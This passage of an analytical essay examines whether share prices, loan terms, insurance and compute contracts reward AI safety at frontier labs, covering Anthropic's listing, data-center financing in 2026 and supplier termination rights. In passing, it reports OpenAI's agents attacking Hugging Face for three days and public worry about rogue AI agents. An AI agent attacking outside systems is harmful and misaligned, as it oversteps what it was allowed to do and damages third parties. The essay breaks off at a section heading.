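Anthropic's listing shows what investors were willing to pay after the company had disclosed the incidents and the existential risks in its prospectus. The company first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and then sold at $83, 12% above the middle of that range. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* relays a Bloomberg report that investors asked for more than $500 billion of shares, over six times what the company initially sold. Other reports put the figure at about seven times.

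Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, even though the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. The gain was close to the historical average for American listings, which is a little under 20% in Ritter's data. Anthropic could therefore have charged more. The difference between the offer price and the first close, on about 980 million shares, was nearly $14 billion.

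Investors still bought shares after the disclosures, but it is harder to tell whether the disclosures lowered the price. Anthropic might have sold its shares at $90 without the incidents, and there is no way to check. Orders also exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they request tend to ask for more than they want.

Within a week the shares had fallen below $83. Investors' explanations in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* include high valuations, the cost of data centers, rising interest rates, sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, analysts blame the number of shares on offer and the way banks distributed them. Mint mentions public concern about rogue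 AI agents but doesn't report anyone selling because of it. Explanations for a price change are often guesses, but if safety had been a major worry for shareholders that week, someone would probably have mentioned it.

Investors did react to Anthropic's business results. According to Mowshowitz, when its slower third-quarter growth became known in October, Anthropic fell by about 4% on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future value. He thinks it would have fallen further if people hadn't already known that its models were having a weak quarter.

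### OpenAI and xAI, whose prices come from negotiation

OpenAI has no public share price, so the best indication of how investors reacted to the Hugging Face attack is its fundraising. The reported cut in its target that autumn may mean that some investors wanted to invest less because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But lenders and investors were becoming more cautious about the whole sector, and OpenAI was about to compete for money with the largest listing in history. A smaller target also doesn't necessarily mean a lower price per share. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he had an incentive to say so before a listing planned for 2027.

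xAI raised money in the middle of the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. On 6 January 2026, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its goal. Press reports valued it at about $230 billion, the same figure that The Wall Street Journal had reported from the talks in November, before the scandal. Investors had probably agreed on the terms by the time the images spread, so the round shows only that the scandal didn't make them abandon it. In February, SpaceX bought xAI for shares, at a valuation of $250 billion. That number says even less about what investors thought of Grok, because Musk controlled both companies.

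Private valuations are a poor way to detect whether investors respond to safety. A lab negotiates one every few months, and much else changes in between. The lab also needs only enough investors to fill the round, so those who stay away because of safety don't affect the price if others take their place. In a public market, pessimists can at least bet against a company by selling borrowed shares. Private investors can also accept a high headline price in return for protections, such as being repaid first if the lab is sold. Their concerns about safety could then affect terms that outsiders never see.

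### Alphabet, Meta and studies of many events

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been public since 2004, which makes its abnormal returns easier to judge. On 8 February 2023, its shares fell 7.7% after Reuters pointed out a factual error about a telescope in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.7%, so with a β of 1 the abnormal return was −6%, which is large for a stock that usually moves by about 2% a day. The error mattered because it made Google look behind its competitors. Microsoft had presented a search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before, and investors were worried that Google would lose its most profitable business.

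Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on Monday 26 February 2024, after its Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate images of people. The wider market barely moved that day. But Google had suspended the feature the previous Thursday, and the shares had not fallen noticeably that Thursday or Friday. Investors may have concluded over the weekend that the episode showed a deeper problem with Google's AI products, or something else may have moved the price.

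Meta's shares hardly moved on 14 August 2025, when Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. This was a more serious safety failure than a wrong answer in an advertisement, but it raised few doubts about Meta's ability to compete, and its advertising business had survived many earlier scandals involving children.

These cases suggest that investors react more to a failure that threatens a company's position in AI than to one that mainly harms other people. I did not choose the cases by a fixed rule, and the best-known ones are famous partly because the shares fell.

 

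*How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) avoids that problem by examining many similar events, 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost 1.3% of their market value on average in the two days after an explosion. The losses grew by about $164 million for each casualty and $1 billion if the accident released toxic chemicals. Investors in chemical companies clearly react to accidents, but those companies face established liability for deaths and pollution, while the legal cost of an AI incident is much less certain.

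Share prices have also reacted to new AI capabilities. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared American companies by how much of their employees' work a language model could do. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares in the companies where it could do the most outperformed shares in those where it could do the least by about 0.4% a day. Investors can therefore respond to AI news across many companies when they see how it affects profits.

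A comparable study of safety incidents would work better with companies like Alphabet than with Anthropic. If the true average effect is 1.3%, as in the chemical industry, a study would need about 20 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes shares whose unexplained daily moves are typically about 2%. For shares as volatile as Anthropic's were in their first days, the study would need nearly 300 incidents.

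### What investors may be rewarding

Some reports on 30 November directly credited safety for the rise. 정 attributes part of it to investors approving of the delay, and 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) claims that Amodei's proposals eased some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models. Neither names an investor who bought for this reason. The explanation is still plausible, because a stolen or uncontrollable model could cost shareholders a lot, and a company that delays training may look better managed.

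It is also possible that most investors ignore safety. The demand for Anthropic's shares after its disclosures and Meta's steady price are both consistent with this. But investors would behave the same way if they had studied an incident carefully and expected it to cost the company nothing. Only a failure that clearly cost the lab a lot of money without moving its share price would show that investors were ignoring safety.

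The cases best fit a third explanation, that investors mainly reward signs of capability and demand. Alphabet's shares fell when its products looked weak. On 30 November, Anthropic's investors had a higher revenue estimate and a possible breakthrough in encryption to consider. They may also have seen the delay as a sign of strength, since a lab that expected to lose its customers to a competitor would be unlikely to delay. However, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in September that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow down had worried some of the startups that use their models.

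Amodei's political proposals could have had commercial value too. He asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. If all labs had to wait, Anthropic would lose less by being careful, and might spend less on compute bought at short notice. Shareholders could support such a law purely out of self-interest, and it might still make AI safer.

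If investors mostly reward capability, share prices give labs a poor incentive. A lab could raise its share price by announcing that its model had done something alarming, but would gain little from months of quiet testing that found nothing. A precaution would help mainly if investors took it as proof that the lab was ahead. A struggling lab that announced the same six-week delay might see its shares fall when it most needed to sell them.

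## Lenders: loan terms, guarantees and the credit tightening of autumn 2026

Lenders should be the most cautious of a lab's capital providers, because they can get back at most their money with interest, while shareholders gain from any rise in the lab's value. In the worked example, the lender wanted the test when the owners preferred to skip it. But most of the lenders who finance frontier AI have never lent to a lab. They lend to companies that own chips or buildings, and are repaid from the rent the lab pays.

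### One loan, from the lender to the lab

Anthropic's expansion with Google's AI chips, called TPUs, is typical. Different lenders financed the chips and the buildings that house them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for the expansion, about $35 billion for the chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings.

Anthropic couldn't easily borrow the money for the chips because it had no credit rating, and neither Google nor Broadcom wanted the chips on its own books, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. So in June 2026, a new special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one set of assets and debts, bought about a million TPUs and leased them to Anthropic. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, banks and other investors lent the vehicle $30 billion as senior debt, which it repays first. Others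 lent $4.5 billion as junior debt, and a subsidiary of the investment firm Apollo put in $0.8 billion and became the vehicle's owner.

If Anthropic stops paying rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips. If the sale doesn't cover the senior debt, Broadcom pays the senior lenders the difference. The table shows what each party would lose if Anthropic stopped paying before repaying anything. The sale prices are invented, and the sums leave out interest and costs.

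| Chips sell for | Senior lenders get back | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders get back | Owner gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35.3 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $30 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $30 billion | $25 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The senior lenders lose money only if both Anthropic and Broadcom fail to pay, and most of them accepted 5.75% interest. The junior lenders have no guarantee and get 8.5%. Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays rent and should reach zero after five years, when the vehicle will have repaid the senior debt.

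The buildings have a separate chain of contracts. TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company, borrowed $3.2 billion to build a data center in New York State. Its tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud, and Google has promised to cover any rent Fluidstack doesn't pay in return for a stake in TeraWulf. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google has backed ten such projects and could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted, but records only $815 million of this on its balance sheet.

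TeraWulf's bondholders therefore have little reason to study Claude. They need TeraWulf to finish the building, Fluidstack to pay the rent, and Google to pay if Fluidstack doesn't. Investors in the chip deal got no early look at Anthropic's accounts, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*, so they are unlikely to have seen its safety tests. That matters little for the senior lenders, who were relying on Broadcom. It is more surprising that the junior investors, who were taking a real risk on Anthropic, lent with no more access than the senior lenders had.

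As guarantor, Broadcom has more reason than the senior lenders to monitor Anthropic, and the $63 billion equipment deal in October considerably increased Broadcom's risk. About $43.5 billion of that financing was senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). UA.News reports that Broadcom guaranteed the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes. If Anthropic owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion, and the lenders and owners not covered by its guarantee would lose the other $16.5 billion.

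The equipment might sell for very little. UA.News cites Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA, who thinks TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic failed, its TPUs would also all come onto the market at once, when Broadcom had just lost a very large customer. The guarantee is therefore worth least if Anthropic fails, which is the event it is meant to cover, although Broadcom could probably still pay.

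### What a halt in training would mean for the lenders

If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months, its lenders would be almost unaffected. In an early draft of its prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend $518 billion, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic would still have to pay rent, and it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. The lenders would have a problem only if the halt lasted long enough for customers to leave and for Anthropic to use up its cash, which after the listing was several times what it owed suppliers in the coming year.

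The same distance makes lenders slow to punish carelessness. A reckless release that caused no expensive accident wouldn't affect them, and neither would an accident that hurt only outsiders. Lenders therefore don't usually obstruct caution, but they don't promote it either.

Suppliers that also lend to Anthropic have terms that depend more closely on what it does, and those terms concern revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, which would cost it about $1.7 billion more a year on the full amount. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

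A lab that withheld a profitable model for a year might miss such a target. The loan terms would then raise the cost of its financing, or reduce the amount, because of its caution. The targets may be so low that a lab would miss them only if its sales collapsed. But a lab close to missing one would have a financial reason to release sooner, and it would be closest to missing one when it was already short of money.

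### How credit tightened

Lenders became more cautious in the late summer of 2026, partly because interest rates had risen everywhere. According to Money.ro's *Boomul AI se lovește de zidul dobânzilor*, by late September the US government was paying 5.17% to borrow for ten years, about a percentage point more than in January, and SoftBank had to offer 9.75% on one of its bonds. Lenders who could earn over 5% from the US Treasury had less reason to risk their money on unfinished data centers.

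Then, in September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico for OpenAI, which showed lenders that a large tenant might not pay its rent on time. Force majeure clauses excuse a company from its obligations when events beyond its control get in the way, in this case delays in getting power to the site. The project was running a year late, according to a person familiar with the notice cited in Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. Oracle wanted the right to defer its rent for up to three years, while remaining liable for the full lease afterwards, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

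About 20 banks had lent $18 billion for construction. The notice didn't put that loan in default, but debt connected with the project traded below 90 cents on the dollar. 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that several large banks became more selective, although people close to the loan believed that Oracle couldn't use the power problem to avoid its payments. SB Energy, which was developing another OpenAI site in Ohio, postponed its stock market listing that week.

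In October, investors turned against CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. By the middle of the month, its shares had fallen 24% and its bonds yielded more than 15%, according to Farrell and Copeland's *Weak links start to show in AI borrowing*. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns at the current price. It rises when the price falls, and it is roughly the interest rate the company would have to pay to borrow again.

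Volta, a neocloud founded earlier in the year, was trying to borrow $5 billion at the time, mostly to buy 36,000 Nvidia chips for a data center in Norway. Anthropic had already signed a six-year contract for the capacity. Even so, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs promised to supply only $1.3 billion if investors didn't want the loan, and made no such promise for the $3.7 billion meant for chips, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Goldman Curb Exposure on $5 Billion Volta AI Loan Sale*. The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* reports that they eventually sold the loan at 95 cents on the dollar, with a yield above 11%. Anthropic's contract evidently wasn't enough to get Volta a cheap loan, though lenders may have been more worried about Volta itself, which had never borrowed before.

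Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that at least 18 data-center financings had double-digit yields by 28 October. Lenders were also becoming less reassured by guarantees from strong companies. An analyst at Citadel Securities told Bloomberg that it might soon be hard to find buyers willing to take more risk on the same few guarantors. Some lenders refused to make chip loans. Infobae reports that the chief executive of the investment firm Ares ruled them out because he didn't know how to estimate how quickly the chips would lose value. It also reports that the Dutch bank ING was trying to sell $500 million of data-center loans.

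Share prices fell as well, and the main US stock indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. But companies still issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 up to the beginning of December, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. More than half of it came from the largest cloud companies, which had borrowed over 2.5 times as much as in all of 2025. In the narrower market for bonds backed by data-center rents and mortgages, issuance was barely keeping pace with 2025, at roughly $22 billion for the year so far, according to Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist cited by Bloomberg.

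Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* describes companies rushing to raise money before it ran out. Oracle sold $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares in early November, after saying in June that it wouldn't borrow again that year. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion in its first bond sale since 2017, even though it was still generating more cash than it spent. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, had to withdraw its listing.

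The differences between borrowers had become very large by the end of November.

| Debt | When | Yield or interest | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Anthropic, senior | June | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips for Anthropic, junior | June | 8.5% | No guarantor |
| Volta's loan | October | Above 11% | A new neocloud with a contract from Anthropic |
| CoreWeave's ordinary bonds | Late November | 18% | CoreWeave alone |
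| CoreWeave's chip loan for Meta | Late November | 7–7.5% expected | Chips and a contract with Meta |

The two CoreWeave figures come from The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. At that point, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70% chance that the company would default within five years. Such prices usually overstate the risk investors expect, because sellers want extra compensation for taking it on. CoreWeave could still borrow at less than half the yield if the money bought chips for Meta.

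The market had not recovered by early December. Over the previous three months, the extra yield that investors demand over safe bonds had risen by 1.18 percentage points for a typical data-center project, but only by 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Banks arranged a $4.3 billion chip loan for CoreWeave on 30 November, according to Whitcombe's *Core Scientific $1.125 billion AI data center loan*. This loan is probably the Meta loan at a slightly smaller size. Core Scientific, CoreWeave's landlord, borrowed $925 million at a rate that rises every few months until the company finds longer-term funding. Lenders were clearly disciplining companies' finances, and with some care.

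### What lenders worried about

Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others working on these loans, and exit clauses were among their main concerns. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could leave if the project was more than three months late. KKR avoided remote sites, which might be useless after the first tenant left. Oaktree's co-chief executive mentioned technological change, construction delays, permits and power. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a guide for lenders, also warns of late grid connections, tenants who are slow to start and equipment that loses value.

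None of the lenders in these accounts asked about the safety of a model, a past incident or the chance that a lab might pause, although they had plenty of reason to. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's prospectus, which disclosed a delayed training run and included warnings of catastrophe, became public two days before Bloomberg's article. Reporters may not have asked about safety, and private loan discussions may have covered it. But people who complained to Bloomberg about permits and building sites would probably have mentioned rogue AI agents if they had threatened a deal.

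Lenders can evidently get new terms into data-center contracts within months when something worries them. A lawyer quoted by Reuters called a contract from January 2026 "massively different" from one signed in September. As far as the public record shows, lenders haven't sought terms on AI safety, probably because they don't expect it to affect whether they get paid.

Lenders' dislike of exit clauses could make caution more expensive. A lab that feared a future model might be too dangerous to train could ask its landlord for the right to cancel computing capacity. The landlord's lenders would see that right as a risk to repayment and demand a higher rate or refuse the loan. The lab would then have to commit to paying for the computers whether or not it used them, so halting training would save it very little.

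Lenders do have a financial interest in preventing an accident that hurts the whole sector. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Its lenders are therefore relying on demand for the chips in 2030, which could fall if a disaster at any lab led governments to restrict large models.

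A working paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su examines how such losses spread. Loans to separate projects can look independent even though the same few customers provide the money to repay them. In the paper's model of a bad period for AI, stopping losses from passing between key firms reduced total private losses by about 30%, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. But a bank that paid to check a lab's safety would share the benefit with every other lender in the sector, including those that paid nothing.

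### Covenants, and what a safety version would need

Lenders usually influence a borrower's conduct through covenants, which typically require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, limit its other debts and spend the loan as agreed. A breach lets lenders demand early repayment, but they more often use it to renegotiate. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that CoreWeave had broken the terms of a $7.6 billion loan, partly by spending some of the money on its expansion in Europe. Blackstone, the main lender, waived the breaches. A lender that was still being paid would probably waive a breach of a safety covenant too.

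Labs have some bank debt of their own. OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line in October 2024, and xAI raised $5 billion in bonds and loans in mid-2025, much of it at 12.5% interest. Anthropic had about $14.8 billion of unused bank credit at the end of September, judging by the difference between its reported liquidity and its cash and investments. Public accounts of these deals don't mention any safety covenants, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because most such agreements are private and the others are hundreds of pages long. Loan contracts also commonly require borrowers to carry insurance and obey the law, so a lab that skipped any safety tests required by law might also breach its loan.

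Sustainability-linked loans are the closest existing model for something more ambitious. In 2017, ING and 15 other banks gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line with an interest rate that fell if its sustainability score improved and rose if the score got worse. Banking associations later published principles for such loans, calling for targets that matter to the borrower's business and an outside check at least once a year.

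*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2022) found no significant improvement in the environmental and social performance of companies that took these loans. One reason may be that the rate usually changes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, 0.05 points is worth $5 million a year, or about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. An increase as large as the one in Broadcom's notes, on the same $42 billion, would cost Anthropic about a week of revenue, which might influence a decision about a short delay.

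A safety-linked loan would also need something to measure. The number of incidents is a poor choice, because a lab could lower its interest rate by not looking for them. It would be better to reward work that an outsider can verify, such as completing an agreed set of tests before each release, passing a security audit, or giving independent evaluators access for a set number of weeks. The evaluator would need to report directly to the lender, and the lab shouldn't be able to replace it with a more lenient one the following year.

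The borrower is often a neocloud or a special purpose vehicle, so a higher rate would punish a company that has no control over the lab's testing. The rate change would reach the lab only if the lease passed it on. Even then, a penalty would take cash from a lab that may be cutting corners because it has too little. A discount for good practice avoids this problem.

Lenders could also require a completed security audit before releasing the next part of a loan. The June chip deal let the vehicle draw its loan in stages, and lenders routinely attach conditions to each stage. An audit condition would give the lab a reason to act before anything went wrong, and would matter most to a lab that needed the cash. It would work only if no other lender offered the same money without the audit.

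### The prospect of a government rescue

Lenders would have even less reason to ask about safety if they expected the government to save a failing lab. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance its chips. She said a "backstop" would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against the same assets. Within hours, she wrote on LinkedIn that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

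The next day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix.

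In a letter to the White House the week before, though, OpenAI had proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and had suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman distinguished between helping the country build chip factories and rescuing his own company. The distinction is reasonable, but subsidies for suppliers would still make it cheaper for OpenAI to expand.

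A denial like this has limited effect because investors act on what they think a future government would do in a crisis. Sacks's argument is sound if one lab fails for its own reasons and its competitors are healthy. It is much less convincing if the same lenders, landlords and guarantors are exposed to all the labs, as Van Nieuwerburgh and Su describe. A government might then rescue the banks or the suppliers and leave the lab's shareholders with nothing, which would teach shareholders to be careful but leave lenders thinking they needn't question their borrowers.

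The yields of autumn 2026 are some evidence that investors didn't widely expect a government rescue, since investors who expected the government to repay CoreWeave's debts wouldn't have demanded 18%. It is harder to tell whether they expected a rescue of the leading labs, whose financing mostly depends on guarantees from Google, Broadcom and others. In an interview published on the day of Friar's remark, Altman had said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort" for AI. He later explained that he meant a catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and not a data center that couldn't pay its debts. A rescue after a catastrophe matters more for safety, because if the public pays for the damage, the lab's investors and lenders don't have to.

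### Insurers

Some insurers take on part of the risk that a borrower won't repay its bank. According to a survey by the broker Willis Towers Watson, cited by Bloomberg, some of these insurers had reached or were nearing their limits on data centers months before October. Like the banks, they were worried about having too much money in one place, and a limit of this kind applies to a lab's data center regardless of how careful the lab is.

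Liability insurers, who pay when a company harms someone else, have more reason to care about safety, but some may stop covering AI claims. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude such claims. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some sources gave a lower figure. Either amount would cover very little of the losses from a disaster. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company, but not the same loss at thousands of customers using the same model.

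Insurers can influence customers only while they stay in the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers that stay make their customers safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but didn't fund the research. People take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research.

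There also has to be a problem for the insurer to correct, and Trout lists several that apply to frontier labs. Labs may lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, may be in financial distress, and may hope for a bailout. They are also racing for customers, they bear the full cost of safety research that also helps their rivals, and their founders may be overconfident. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already push companies to avoid ordinary product failures. This fits Tsoy's model, in which labs can profit from preventing errors that cost their customers money.

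But this is hard to achieve, because the insurer has to be able to assess the risk and profit from reducing it. In the worked example, insurance against the 200 of harm to other people changed the lab's choice because the lab paid a premium of 20 only if it released without testing. An insurer who can't tell whether the lab has tested must charge the same in both cases, so the premium doesn't affect the decision. Trout discusses critics of the idea, who point out that insurers have often underpriced risks to win customers, or taught customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

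Trout therefore doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to discipline developers' safety practices. He proposes that the law require the few largest developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own together. This mutual wouldn't need to cut prices to compete, and its members would have a reason to check on one another because they would share the cost of accidents. The law would forbid a lab from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, since the lab would only be promising to pay itself.

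The nuclear industry has something similar. American law requires each reactor operator to buy $500 million of liability cover. If an accident causes greater losses, all operators must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover suggests that AI would need a much larger fund, and that even this would leave the worst losses uncovered.

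A lab short of money would be tempted to drop voluntary insurance early, since it costs cash now and pays out mostly to other people. A legal requirement would prevent that, but it would help less if the whole sector ran short at once, because the members of the mutual would need money from one another that none of them had.

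## Compute suppliers: contracts, rules of use and the power to cut off

A compute supplier could stop a lab's work within minutes, while a lender that loses confidence in a borrower may need months to get its money back. A lab needs chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. Very few companies can supply as many chips as a frontier lab needs, so a lab would struggle to replace a large supplier. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described access to compute as the key constraint on AI development, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

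*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld, and only a few companies make the best ones. But the paper is mainly about how governments could use this control. A supplier acting on its own needs to know what the lab is doing, have a contractual right to intervene, and be willing to lose the lab's fees.

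### What CoreWeave can see and stop at OpenAI

Most contracts between labs and their suppliers are secret, but the AI cloud provider CoreWeave filed a partly redacted one with the SEC. The *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, gives CoreWeave very little power over OpenAI's safety practices.

CoreWeave is not allowed to read the data that OpenAI stores or processes on its machines unless the law requires it to. It can collect statistics such as uptime, error rates and how much capacity is in use. It could therefore tell that OpenAI was running a large cluster at full load, but not whether the cluster was training a dangerous model or testing one.

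OpenAI promises to obey the law and CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, but CoreWeave gave up the right to end the contract if OpenAI breaks that promise. Its only remedy is to make OpenAI pay when someone else brings a claim over the misuse. The contract's usual limit on damages doesn't apply to these payments, so they could be very large, but OpenAI owes them only if a victim identifies CoreWeave's computers as part of the cause and sues.

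CoreWeave may suspend the service only in a few situations:

- a court or law enforcement agency orders it to
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand
- the two companies have agreed on an outage, for example for maintenance
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control prevents it from supplying the service
- OpenAI doesn't pay its bills

OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any time in the next four months. It must report any security breach that affects CoreWeave's systems or confidential information within 72 hours. The published text does not require OpenAI to report a dangerous capability, or an attack by its models on another company, so CoreWeave might learn about such a safety failure from the news.

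These terms make commercial sense. A lab would be reluctant to build its business on computers that a supplier could switch off whenever it disapproved of a model, and CoreWeave's lenders want rent that nobody can easily interrupt. Smaller customers face much stricter rules. xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, which cover its AI models and not compute leases, let xAI monitor accounts and close them immediately at its discretion.

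### How Anthropic's contracts can end

Tom's Hardware lists the termination terms that Anthropic described in its October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | The same, for a breach by Google |
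| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each lease's start | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
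| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the site in time; Anthropic can also leave after a serious breach or missed delivery targets |

These terms mostly concern Anthropic's right to leave, which matters to its shareholders. The suppliers may have rights to suspend service that the prospectus doesn't describe.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon, a typical long commitment, guarantees Amazon at least $110 billion of business, but Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board. Amazon has also built a data center campus, Rainier, specifically for Anthropic's models. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would have to find another user for the campus.

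SpaceX can leave its compute deal with Anthropic much more easily. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), neither side can cancel part of the capacity before January 2027 or the rest before March 2027. Cancelling after that requires 90 days' notice, so the first part could end around late April at the earliest and the rest around late June.

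Three months' notice gives SpaceX some bargaining power over Anthropic's general conduct, but it is far too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days. If a supplier had given 90 days' notice on the day OpenAI found out what its agents had done, the computers would have kept running until mid-October.

### The "Humanity Clause"

Musk reportedly holds a much stronger right. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) described an alleged "Humanity Clause" in May that would let SpaceX take back the capacity if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity." Musk also wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and nobody had set off his "evil detector".

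The published terms don't include such a clause. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that gives the original fee as $1.25 billion a month and states that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the same terms. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus five months later also match, except for the higher fee and later dates.

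A prospectus only summarises a contract, so the clause could exist. But a right to remove such a large part of Anthropic's compute without notice would have mattered to anyone buying its shares, so Anthropic's lawyers had strong reason to disclose it. Musk was more likely describing what he would want to do, or an ordinary rule against harmful use.

Musk has given a different reason for the short contract, saying that SpaceX wanted to reserve capacity for its own AI work. In Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he says SpaceX asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point". Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* quotes him calling the agreement a 180-day lease, followed by a period in which either side could cancel.

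Even a real clause would be an unreliable safeguard, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. Musk's Grok competes with Claude. In February, he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against several groups, including white people and men, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A supplier with those views and a rival product might cut off a careful lab for political or commercial reasons and leave a careless one alone.

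### What a one-month cut-off would cost SpaceX

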